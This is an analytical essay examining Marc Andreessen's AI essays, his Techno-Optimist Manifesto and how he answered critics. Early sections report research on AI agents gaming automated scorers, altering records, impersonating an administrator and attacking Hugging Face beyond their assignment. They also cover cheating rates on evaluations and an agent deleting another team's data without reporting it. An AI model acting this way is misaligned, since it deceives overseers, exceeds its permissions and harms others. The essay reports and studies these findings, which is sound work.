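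METR says it did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. It also had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and describes them as often unreliable. In the cases METR saw, the reasoning of the agents it studied about altering records was aimed at the automated scorer, not at people.

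METR also does fairly well on the disclosure test. It reports that it took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 of free computing, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. It also reports that it made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

Commentators disagree about how to describe such events. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), the technology writer Glyn Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hides more important issues. He still finds some of the details worrying, including agents that impersonated the administrator of a German-language wiki. One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Moody's caution about language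 is sound, because METR observed text and actions, not feelings. But the agents pursued something their owner didn't want, and we can see that without attributing feelings to them.

### Is the worry unscientific?

Andreessen's second argument is that people who fear extinction hold a "non-scientific" position. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know we were getting into a danger zone. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it is false, and the philosopher Karl Popper treated this as the mark of a scientific theory.

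The claim that AI might one day kill everyone does fail Popper's test, because no number of uneventful years could refute it. A dated forecast would pass, but if it came true, nobody would survive to confirm it. Andreessen's own claims are no easier to test. Only a catastrophe could disprove his statement that AI "will not destroy the world", and he sets no deadline for his promise that AI will save it.

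People handle other unprecedented dangers by testing the parts. Suppose a reactor's main cooling pump fails in one year out of 1,000, and the backup pump fails to start one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the reactor loses both pumps about once in 100,000 years (1/1,000 × 1/100). Engineers can check both numbers without ever seeing a meltdown. They can also discover that the failures aren't independent, for instance because one flood would disable both pumps. Nobody has trustworthy numbers of this kind for AI, so any stated probability of extinction is largely a judgement. But several of the component claims can be tested, including whether models break rules when doing so is rewarded, whether training stops this behavior, and whether it spreads from one agent to another.

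Researchers had answers to some of these questions by late 2026. Most of the work concerns "reward hacking", which means satisfying a task's automatic check while defeating its purpose. Human inspectors and AI judges both make mistakes in detecting it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore plants a shortcut in each task, so that a program can reliably detect whether the agent used it.

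Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, went further and ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, committing to their design before collecting the data. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, with no example to copy. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Andreessen had asked what would falsify the hypothesis. Equal rates in these last two groups would have counted heavily against the claim that cheating spreads.

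In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported more broadly that every model it tested for cheating on its hacking evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI counts any out-of-bounds shortcut as cheating and does not assume an intention to deceive. In one evaluation, which AISI had misconfigured so that it could not be solved, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. When testers asked models about their conduct afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

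AISI found no clear trend of more capable models cheating more often, contrary to what a pessimist might have predicted, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. Figures from Gray Swan, an AI security company, suggest the same. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 20 models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Two Google models released within days of it, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%.

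Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that the seven lowest all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. In one example of what the test counts, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

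Observers can measure these differences, track them and compare them with a developer's promises, so the charge of being unscientific no longer fits this part of the subject. The charge was fairer in 2023, when much less of this work existed. Andreessen's third question remains the hardest. Gray Swan can report that a model cheats in 8% of runs, but nobody has established what percentage would be dangerous. SB 1047's computing threshold was one attempt to define a danger level, and it was the governor's main objection to the bill.

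### From cheating to extinction

Gray Swan files its cheating benchmark under "loss of control", one of its four areas of catastrophic risk, and the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reflects the same inference from small tasks to higher-stakes ones. The inference is plausible, but the tracker does not test it. Vaid's results support a limited version, that cheating carried over from one problem to another. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. These results do not show whether cheating would carry over from a coding task to an act that could kill people, and a model might well treat the two very differently.

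The argument that AI could cause extinction needs several further steps. An AI system would have to be able to kill or permanently overpower billions of people and pursue something that required this or caused it as a side effect, and people would have to fail to notice or stop it. The July agents had a narrow aim. Many of them stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. They never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

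Low cheating rates also support the optimists, since they suggest that developers can train much of the behaviour away. But a rate of 0.8% would still mean 800 cheating runs in every 100,000, and AISI warns that even if the rate stays the same, more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched can accept all of these findings and still dispute the remaining steps. Andreessen's 2023 claim ruled out that position, because he said the idea of AI causing extinction was a confusion about what sort of thing AI is.

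### Baptists and Bootleggers

Much of the rest of Andreessen's case is about the people who warn about AI. He borrows an idea that the economist Bruce Yandle introduced in 1983 to explain laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the legal shops had to close. Andreessen applies the idea to Prohibition and then to AI. The Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. The Bootleggers are the heads of AI companies who want regulation to protect them from startups and open-source rivals. He writes that the Bootleggers usually win and that the sincere reformers serve as their cover.

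His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks are now much larger. This is suggestive, but it does not show that the law caused the growth, and he does not estimate how much the banks would have grown without it.

The argument has some force as a warning about politics. The head of OpenAI asked the Senate for regulation in May 2023, shortly before the essay appeared, and rules with high fixed costs tend to favour large firms. But it was a poor guide to the fight over SB 1047, because OpenAI, Google and Meta, which by its logic should have been the Bootleggers, opposed the bill.

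The argument also does not bear on whether AI is dangerous. Andreessen accepts that the Bootleggers can win "even when the Baptists are right". He says that impugning people's motives is not enough and promises to judge their arguments on the merits. But he follows his page on extinction with three more explanations of why people believe AI could cause it, and Jacobs objected that this abuse took the place of an answer.

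Andreessen's first explanation for why builders of AI talk about its dangers is vanity. He suggests they want to make their work sound important, and recalls John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer and the atomic bomb, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. That may be true of some builders, but it fits Geoffrey Hinton badly, since he had left Google a month before the essay appeared and said he wanted to speak freely about the risks. The essay links to the *New York Times* report of his departure.

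The second is money. Andreessen says that professional AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers" and that readers should treat their statements accordingly. A salary is a fair reason for caution, by Elizabeth Anderson's criteria as well as his. But one of the links he gives as evidence that people are paid to attack AI leads to a Stanford page about a report on AI's progress and risks. Jacobs followed the link and found researchers, already employed by the university, who had described many benefits as well as some causes for concern. Jacobs called the claim "a plain old lie". The source does not support the claim, but calling it a lie goes too far, because the citation may have been careless.

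The third is that concern about AI risk has become a cult. Andreessen quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society that only dramatic events can bring about, and inserts references to AI in square brackets throughout. He adds to the part about believers being rewarded in a purified world that AI's critics hope at least to be acknowledged as right.

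This method is weak because it easily fits other beliefs, including Andreessen's own. He also expects AI to transform society, calls for a dramatic effort to drive it into the economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can", and promises a warmer and richer world in which the engineers are "heroes, every one". None of this shows that he leads a cult. He does have some evidence about particular groups, including a link to a former insider's account of two Bay Area organisations concerned with AI risk. Unhealthy behaviour in such groups would be a good reason not to join them, but it is not evidence about neural networks.

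Andreessen also treats an unusual proposal as typical. He describes people worried about AI as calling for restrictions up to "military airstrikes on datacenters", a reference to an article by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted states to enforce an international ban by force if necessary. Jacobs, who thinks Yudkowsky eccentric, notes that he is about as far from a typical critic of AI as possible.

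### The risk that Andreessen grants

Andreessen agrees with the fifth fear, writing that there is "no question" AI will enable criminals, terrorists and hostile states to do more harm. He opposes a ban as futile, because AI is "math and code" that anyone can learn from free courses, and stopping it would take a police state. Instead, he proposes that governments enforce existing laws, since hacking, bank theft, terrorism and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and that everyone use AI for defence, for example to protect computer networks or to prove that a video is genuine.

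The futility argument is strong for small models and for any model its maker has already published. It is weaker for the most advanced models, which need expensive chips and, by the time of SB 1047, were heading towards training costs of $100 million. Few terrorists can train one of those, so a small number of companies decide whether to release or protect such models.

The appeal to existing law is also incomplete. Punishment deters people who expect to be alive and free afterwards, and after a bioweapon attack it comes too late. Andreessen recognises this and says that prevention should come first, so his argument depends mostly on defence. Whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between weapons. A company can repair a software flaw within hours of AI finding it, while a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute.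 Andreessen says he has no doubt that defence will win, but he gives no evidence for it.

Jacobs asked who would do all this defensive work, given Andreessen's dislike of government. The essay's closing plan answers this by having governments "working in partnership with the private sector" on each area of risk, but it places no duty on the companies that build the models. This omission mattered a year later, when SB 1047 listed harms including mass-casualty weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, which belong to the one category of risk that Andreessen had accepted. His firm's opposition to the bill was still consistent with the essay, because he had written that "we don't even need new laws" to deal with that category.

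## What does the Techno-Optimist Manifesto claim, and on what evidence?

In "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen addressed his opponents' fears one at a time. Four months later, in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", he mostly stated what he believed. The manifesto has about 5,200 words in 15 parts, and so many line breaks that Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, compared its layout to a poem. It opens with "We are being lied to."

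Andreessen builds his case on growth, which he says comes from more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources have limits, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going forever. He thinks free markets are the best way to organise technology, and he calls the combination the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. He wants people to speed it up deliberately, raise energy use a thousandfold and welcome a world population of 50 billion or more. He describes AI as a "universal problem solver".

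The "We believe" statements mix values ("We believe in greatness") with claims about economics, and none has a reference. Instead, Andreessen ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" to read "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". Three are social media accounts, and one, John Galt, is a character in an Ayn Rand novel. The list includes the economists behind some of his claims, so a persistent reader can work out whom he means, but not which book or page. He also paraphrases a few lines of the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti's *Futurist Manifesto* of 1909, replacing "poetry" with "technology", and there credits only "a manifesto of a different time and place".

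### "Existential risk" as an enemy

Near the end, Andreessen says society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" for six decades, and he lists 12 names it has operated under. "Existential risk" comes first. The others include "sustainability", "social responsibility", "risk management", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", which is the industry's term for keeping fraud, abuse and illegal material off online platforms. He says many of the ideas behind the campaign derive from communism, but he doesn't trace the history of any of them.

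The manifesto gives no argument that AI could not cause a catastrophe. Andreessen had offered one in June, with steps that readers could examine, but in October he only classified the worry as an enemy. He says that his enemies are bad ideas and "not bad people", but also that people captured by these ideas suffer from "ressentiment", which he describes as a mix of resentment, bitterness and rage. He is guessing at why they hold their views and does not address the views themselves.

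The list also groups people who have little in common. An engineer who writes software to catch scammers has no reason to agree with a de-growth campaigner, who wants rich economies to shrink. Many of those who worry about AI risk work at AI companies and are excited by the technology. Andreessen's own principle that more technology can solve any material problem would be a good reason to fund research on controlling AI, since that is technology too.

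Two of the people Andreessen lists as patron saints also fit his list of enemies quite well. In 1955 Bertrand Russell published a manifesto with Albert Einstein warning that nuclear war might put an end to the human race. That year John von Neumann also wrote the essay "Can We Survive Technology?". Andreessen promises that anyone who reads the people on his list "will become a Techno-Optimist", but reading these two could give someone a serious interest in existential risk.

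### Slowing AI as "a form of murder"

The manifesto's strongest language is about delaying AI. Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls it "a form of murder" when people die because somebody prevented the AI that would have saved them. He says AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.

This is partly right. If a drug that saves 1,000 lives a month arrives six months late, 6,000 people die who could have lived. Nobody can name them, so officials and voters may give them less weight than the known victims of a harmful drug. An argument about AI policy that ignores such deaths is incomplete.

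But the claim covers "any" deceleration, and it is false for many kinds. Delaying a video generator by three months does not delay any cure. Even for an AI system that designs drugs, the slowest step may be clinical trials or manufacturing, in which case releasing the model later does patients little harm.

Delay can also save lives. Andreessen had accepted in June that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile states do more harm, so time spent testing or protecting a model might prevent some deaths. Suppose AI research tools would save 100,000 lives a year, so that a three-month delay would lose 25,000. If testing during those months cut the chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 10 million people from 1% to 0.5%, it would save 50,000 lives on average, twice as many as the delay lost. If it cut the chance only to 0.8%, it would save 20,000, and the delay would do more harm than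 good. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect. Andreessen offers none, and by writing "any" he commits himself to the same answer whatever the figures are.

"Murder" ordinarily means killing someone deliberately and unlawfully. A person who holds back a model to test it is trying to prevent deaths. If they misjudge the risks, they have made a bad decision, perhaps a terrible one, but they have not committed murder.

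Some philosophers think that letting people die is as bad as killing them, and they could accept something like Andreessen's equation. But it would then apply far more widely than he suggests. An investor who put $100 million into a games studio when a medical company needed the money would also be guilty, as would anyone who defeated a safety law that would have saved lives.

### The inventor's 2%

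Several of the manifesto's claims are specific enough to check. Andreessen's figure for how little inventors earn from their inventions is correct, and so is his comparison of carbon emissions, except for its last few words. His account of the precautionary principle is wrong, as is his claim that comparative advantage guarantees high employment.

Andreessen writes that the economist William Nordhaus "has shown" that creators of technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, while the other 98% goes to society. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that Nordhaus estimated the creators' share at about 2.2%, using data on American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He based that figure on two other estimates, that innovators at first capture about 7% of the gain from an innovation and that their extra profit then shrinks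 by about 20% a year as rivals copy them and prices fall.

A simplified example shows how 7% becomes 2%. An invention saves the economy $100 million every year. Its maker earns $7 million from it in the first year and 20% less each year after that. After 16 years the maker has earned about $34 million and the economy has gained $1.6 billion, so the maker's share is roughly 2%.

The figure is an average over half a century and a whole economy. Andreessen goes too far when he concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic", since most innovators would have kept more if they could. The estimate also measures economic gains without subtracting harms that nobody pays for, such as pollution or accidents, a limit Nordhaus knows well from his Nobel-winning work on the economics of climate change.

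Whether the average carries over to AI depends on competition. If many companies sell similar models, prices will fall quickly and users will get nearly all the benefit, as Andreessen expects. If one company pulls far ahead and keeps its methods secret, its profits might shrink by much less than 20% a year. Data that end in 2001 can't show which is more likely.

Nordhaus used the estimate as a warning to investors. Between 1995 and 2000, the stock market value of "new economy" companies rose by about $6 trillion. In his illustration, that rise would make sense if the companies could keep 90% of the value they created, but the historical share was about 2%. If the 2% share also holds for AI, AI companies, including those in a16z's funds, will keep very little of the value they create, though 2% of an enormous sum could still make their owners rich.

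### Carbon emissions per person

Andreessen says there is no inherent conflict between his techno-capital machine and nature. As evidence, he writes that US carbon emissions per person are lower than they were 100 years ago, "even without nuclear power". According to EconDash's *CO2 per capita* (2026), US emissions per person peaked at 21.53 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1973 and had fallen to about 14.5 tonnes by 2025. Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, notes that the 2024 figure was below the 1940 figure.

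A rough calculation is enough for 1923, a century before the manifesto. The United States mined about 600 million tonnes of coal that year and had about 112 million people. Burning a tonne of coal releases roughly 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so coal accounted for about 13 tonnes per person. Oil and gas added about three more, for a total of about 16. That is a tonne or two above the current figure, so Andreessen is right. He would probably have been wrong about 1922, when a long miners' strike cut coal output.

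The phrase "even without nuclear power" is false if Andreessen meant it literally. In 2024 the United States had 94 working reactors, the largest fleet in the world, and they supplied 19% of the power sector's electricity, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *The United States operates the world's largest nuclear power plant fleet*. Ember, an energy research group, ranks nuclear power as the country's largest source of low-carbon electricity.

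Together, those reactors can produce nearly 97 gigawatts, or about 765 million megawatt-hours a year if they run 90% of the time. Gas plants would release around 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour, and coal plants about one tonne. Spread across 340 million Americans, replacing the reactors would add 0.9 tonnes per person a year with gas and more than two with coal, which would cancel most or all of the improvement since 1923.

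Andreessen may have meant "without the reactors we should have built", since just before this he regrets that the country never built the 1,000 plants President Nixon called for in 1973. If so, the sentence is true but badly worded.

Even the accurate part only weakly supports his larger point. According to Our World in Data's *CO₂ emissions per capita*, figures of this kind assign the emissions from making imported steel to the country that produced it, so some of the fall may reflect factories that moved abroad. And the climate responds to total emissions, and America's are well over twice as high as in 1923 because its population has tripled.

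### Where the precautionary principle came from

The precautionary principle is roughly the idea that uncertainty about a serious danger is no excuse for doing nothing about it. Andreessen writes that it "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power", which he considers perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime.

Historians trace the precautionary principle to environmental law, chiefly rules about clean air. OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites two early examples: a Swedish environmental act of 1969, which let authorities act on a risk without proving that harm would follow, and West Germany's Clean Air Act of 1970. The German name, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, means roughly "principle of taking care in advance". Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*,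 also traces it to German clean-air legislation, and dates its first appearance in English-language documents to 1982. In *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994), Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen traces it further back, to German ideas of good household management in the 1930s.

A clause in Germany's Atomic Energy Act, which Cousy discusses in *The Precautionary Principle* (1996), comes closest to supporting Andreessen. It allows the authorities to license a nuclear plant only if the operator has taken every precaution that current science and technology require. But the clause set a condition for building plants, and parliament originally passed the law partly to promote nuclear power.

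Andreessen would have been right to say that people later used the principle against nuclear power. The OECD describes opponents doing so by the early 1990s, citing the unknowable long-term risks of radioactive waste. It also reports a much broader backlash after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Countries opened 409 reactors in the 32 years before Chernobyl and connected only 194 in the three decades after it. Given the danger from climate change, the OECD asks whether a genuinely precautionary government would now avoid nuclear power "or rather the opposite". This question is close to Andreessen's complaint, although the OECD takes the principle seriously.

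Andreessen also claims that the precautionary principle would have prevented almost all progress since humans learned to use fire. Whether that is true depends on the version of the principle, and the OECD cites a count of at least 19 definitions. The strictest require the inventor to prove that a new thing is safe, and fire would have failed that test. The best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under that wording, people could have used fire while taking precautions such as building hearths.

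### Comparative advantage and jobs

"Comparative advantage" is the economist David Ricardo's explanation of why even the best producer benefits from trade. A surgeon who types faster than her assistant still hires the assistant, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend operating. Andreessen explains the idea correctly, but he then says that in a properly free market it "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology", which does not follow.

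Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage concerns who should do which work. The textbook version assumes that everybody has a job, so it cannot prove that everybody will. In 1933 about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, although comparative advantage was as true then as in 1929. Andreessen could reply that the market of 1933 was not "properly free", but if every spell of mass unemployment counts as proof that the market wasn't free enough, no evidence could refute his claim. In June he had dismissed the fear of extinction as unscientific because no evidence could refute it.

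Comparative advantage also doesn't determine how high wages will be. Suppose a machine can translate in one hour what takes a person ten. If an hour of machine time costs $2, customers will pay the person at most 20 cents an hour. If machines are so scarce that a drug company will pay $500 for an hour on one, a customer who wants a translation has to outbid the drug company or hire the person, and will pay the person up to $50 an hour. Comparative advantage holds in both cases, so there is some wage at which hiring the person makes sense, but only the second wage is enough to live on.

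So the dispute depends on whether machine time will stay scarce, and Andreessen hopes it won't. He wants to make intelligence and energy "too cheap to meter", which would produce something like the 20-cent wage. His best answer is that goods would become very cheap too, so a tiny wage might buy a lot. That may hold for food and clothes but is much less likely for land.

Andreessen's better evidence is historical. Wages in industrial countries rose enormously over 300 years of new machinery, and he points out that in 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before. This is a good reason to doubt predictions that the next machine will end work. But earlier machines took over some tasks and left people the rest, so this history is a poor guide to a machine that can do every task. Andreessen nonetheless claims that high employment is guaranteed at any level of technology.

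### Does a manifesto have to prove anything?

A defender could say that all this checking misunderstands the genre. A manifesto is meant to rally people who already half agree. Nobody expects footnotes in one, and the words "We believe" mark this one as a creed. A week after publication, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), in *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist*, presented it as a "vision for the future". Some reporters read it as a performance. Fortune (2023) called Andreessen an "expert provocateur" and thought the style more notable than the substance.

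This defence works for much of the manifesto. "We believe in adventure" needs no source, and a manifesto does not have to include endnotes. The defence also excuses some exaggeration, perhaps even the word "murder", which few readers will have taken as a legal claim.

The Techno-Optimist Manifesto presents some of its claims as established fact rather than belief. Andreessen writes that Nordhaus "has shown" his estimate, and ends the argument with "QED", the phrase that mathematicians put at the end of a proof. He also writes that 300 years of history "prove" that technology raises wages. He states the origin of the precautionary principle outright, without "We believe" in front of it. A rallying text can do without citations, but readers still remember and repeat its factual claims.

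The manifesto is also meant to affect policy. Andreessen calls Techno-Optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and denies being a utopian. Meyer (2023) disputes both claims in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer is right at least about the politics, because Andreessen takes sides on universal basic income, nuclear licensing, military strength and the pace of AI, all of which are decisions for governments.

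Andreessen also sets a higher standard for himself than the genre requires. He professes belief in the truth, in "the actual Scientific Method", in free inquiry and in testing ideas empirically. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the ignorance of experts, and credits him with preferring questions without answers to "answers that can't be questioned". Longino would allow us to judge him by these standards, and by them he does poorly. "Guarantees", "QED" and "any deceleration" leave no room for questions, and he calls delay murder, which makes it hard to ask whether some delay might be wise. The Pixel Envy blog post *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* criticises this absolutist framing for working against disagreement and fact-checking. His list of 56 patron saints has a similar fault, because it offers authorities in place of evidence.

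Andreessen lists the "credentialed expert worldview" among his enemies, calling it "unelected, and unaccountable" and insulated from the consequences of its mistakes. He has a point, since an adviser who helped to stop a nuclear programme will seldom be penalised for the coal smoke that followed. But Andreessen is unelected too, and a government scientist, whom a committee or a court can question, is more accountable in Bovens's sense than an essayist. Andreessen trusts markets to discipline people who get things wrong, but the manifesto is free, so customers cannot punish its errors by refusing to buy it.

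University experts at least publish how they reach their conclusions. Nordhaus, a Yale professor, set out his data and method, so anyone can check the 2% figure. For the claim about the precautionary principle, Andreessen gave readers only the list of names to check.

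## Did Andreessen answer his critics or revise his claims?

Within about three weeks of publishing his first essay, Andreessen had discussed it with his business partner Martin Casado, with Ben Thompson of Stratechery, and with Sam Harris, an author and podcaster who has warned about advanced AI for years. After the manifesto he took questions from listeners, and in January 2024 he talked with the economist Tyler Cowen. How far this counts in his favour depends on what people asked him and whether he answered.

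### Harris and Thompson

Harris was the most committed opponent in the group. He has argued since a 2016 talk that a machine far more capable than people could destroy them without hating them. People don't hate ants, but they will usually destroy an anthill that is in the way of a building project. Like Stuart Russell's coffee robot, the example involves no hostility, so Andreessen's argument from evolution does not answer it.

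The debate came out on 28 June 2023. *Debating the Future of AI* (Harris, 2023) lists the topics, including the significance of evolution and the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, but does not record who said what about them. Andreessen therefore deserves credit for facing a determined critic on the weakest parts of his case, but the list does not show how well he answered.

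Thompson was gentler. In the transcript on Stratechery, he told Andreessen that he mostly agreed with him and was only "putting up a little bit of a defense", but he still asked good questions. He began with chimpanzees, which might once have felt relaxed about the arrival of a smarter species and now live in zoos. Andreessen replied that conflict shaped every living species, whereas people build machine intelligence as a tool and it contains only "what we design into it". This repeats the essay's argument, and Patel's objection to the essay still applies.

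Thompson then asked about accidents, using the "paperclip problem". In this thought experiment, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, somebody tells a superintelligent machine to make paperclips and it turns everything, including people, into paperclips. It relies on the "orthogonality thesis", the idea that a system's intelligence does not determine what it wants. Andreessen called this a fallacy. He said the machine would have to be clever enough to evade every control, yet "so stupid that all it wants to do is make paperclips".

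Thompson raised the strongest objection in the interview when he suggested that Andreessen's own argument was orthogonal too, since Andreessen expected AI to be more intelligent than people and to have no drive at all. Andreessen separates intelligence from motives when he says that a brilliant machine will want nothing, but he ties them together when he says that it could not have a foolish goal. The two views would be consistent if AI had no goals of its own and interpreted instructions sensibly, but Andreessen didn't make that argument. He compared orthogonality to the Marxist theory of false consciousness and then changed the subject to moral reasoning. He said that some people say a dangerous AI would be incapable of moral reasoning, but that anyone can have a good moral argument with a chatbot today.

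The point about chatbots has evidence behind it, and it counts against anyone who expected powerful machines to be too simple to understand human values. Bostrom instead worried that a machine might understand perfectly well what people meant and pursue something else. Being able to reason about right and wrong does not guarantee good conduct in people. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that it doesn't in AI either, since most of the agents that carried it out knew they were exceeding their assignment.

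### What would change his mind?

Andreessen complained to Thompson, as he had in the essay, that the people he calls doomers offer no testable hypothesis. When Thompson asked for his own, Andreessen asked in reply whether existing systems were seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth. Thompson later asked whether anything could change his mind. Andreessen said he would reconsider if an AI "starts to do incredibly devious things that it has decided to do", such as building its own chip factories or fusion generator. Thompson asked whether he meant that people could then pull the plug. Instead of answering, Andreessen added the example of an AI that hired a hitman to kill him, and said people should be alarmed at that point.

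This is better than anything on the subject in the essay, but it contradicts the essay. If fear of AI were a category error, as Andreessen claimed there, no event could justify it. By naming behaviour that ought to alarm people, he treated the danger as possible but unlikely. That is closer to LeCun's position than to his own of a few weeks earlier, and he did not remark on the change.

He also set a very high standard. An AI with its own chip factory would probably be beyond anyone's control already, and an AI that could run on other people's computers would not need a factory. The agents of July 2026 match none of his examples, but they arguably match his general description, because they tried to hide their actions from a scorer and attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. He could fairly object that it is disputed whether they "decided" anything, but he would then need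 to say what would count as a machine's decision.

Andreessen did address the fact that some of the people worried about AI helped to invent it. He said that inventors are often bad at predicting how their inventions will affect society, and he cited physicists who campaigned against nuclear power. That is a fair warning about forecasts of unemployment or war. It applies much less to whether a trained network can end up pursuing something its makers never intended, because Hinton and Bengio have spent their careers studying networks.

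Thompson asked Andreessen what he would say to people who applied the same reasoning to him, as the founder of Netscape. Andreessen said "for sure" he worried about being wrong, and called himself "one voice among many". He said he held what the economist Thomas Sowell called the constrained vision, in which society is complicated, people know little, and improvement comes in small steps. Thompson pointed out that he sounded quite unconstrained about the benefits of AI. Andreessen replied that the benefits would also arrive a step at a time, and that Heaven on Earth would have to wait. This was a modest and reasonable answer, but four months later his manifesto proposed linking intelligence and energy in a feedback loop to "drive them both to infinity".

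### Conversations among friends

Other hosts challenged him less. In the October 2023 podcast *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answered questions that listeners had posted on X. This was more open than publishing an essay and saying nothing further, but the podcast was their own firm's, and the only other person in the conversation was Andreessen's co-founder. According to StationLM's transcript, Horowitz warned listeners to be careful with anyone who finds a problem in a new technology and concludes that "we have to stop the new technology". Some campaigners do argue that way, but Patel and the partners of Point Nine did not, so Horowitz was answering a cruder criticism than theirs.

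The newsletter *Faster, Please!* also interviewed Andreessen about the manifesto, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. The host wrote that he had yet to find a sentence, or even a word, in the manifesto that he disagreed with. He was open with his readers about this, but an interviewer who disagreed with some of the manifesto would have been better placed to test its ideas.

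*Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (Cowen, 2024) records an interview held before an audience at a16z's American Dynamism Summit on 30 January 2024. Cowen asked Andreessen about topics including open-source models, energy and President Biden's order on AI. Andreessen called the order's direct requirements "quite benign" but complained that it had invited about 15 agencies to claim authority over AI.

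Cowen did not press Andreessen on loss of control, and the part of their conversation most relevant to AI risk was an answer about defence. Andreessen said that every threat from AI needs a corresponding defence, such as AI that protects computer networks or shoots down drones. He raised the cynic's objection himself, that this is only an arms race that leaves nobody better off. He replied that the defences would be worth building anyway, because hackers, missiles and enemy aircraft already exist.

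That improves on the essay, where he said only that he was confident defence would win. The argument works well for hacking, where better defences also stop today's criminals. But it shows only that defences are useful, not that they will keep up with the attackers. a16z published the talk in March as *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), and the title suggests that little of the talk challenged the manifesto.

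### Blocking critics

The most damaging report about Andreessen's treatment of critics is that he permanently blocked Patel on Twitter after Patel responded to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* with counterarguments. The report comes from a copy of Wikipedia's article on the manifesto, which cites a *New Yorker* story of 18 March 2024.

Patel's critique, "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI", dates from June 2023 and concerns the first essay. The manifesto did not come out until 16 October. Wikipedia's editors have probably confused the two essays, unless Patel also criticised the manifesto somewhere less prominent. Andreessen must have blocked him by March 2024, and may have done so before the manifesto came out if the June critique was the reason.

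"Permanently" may also be too strong. When Thompson asked why he blocked people who disagreed with him, Andreessen said he used Twitter in "single-player mode", to expose himself to new ideas. He followed 22,000 accounts, so he would follow or block somebody based on a single tweet. He also said he would unblock anyone who asked once. Thompson confirmed this, since Andreessen had blocked him too and unblocked him after an email.

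Andreessen's habit of blocking critics predates the essays. Fortune (2021) reported that he blocked Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, in December 2021. Dorsey had been arguing that venture capitalists and their backers, not the public, would own "web3", a proposed internet built on the technology behind cryptocurrencies.

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, says that Andreessen blocked him and "tons of other journalists". Masnick is a hard critic to dismiss. In Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023), he describes himself as a techno-optimist, says he agrees with 60 to 70% of what Andreessen says, and discloses that Andreessen once gave the site a small donation when it was sued. He does not say when or why Andreessen blocked him, so the block cannot be counted as a reaction to his criticism of the manifesto.

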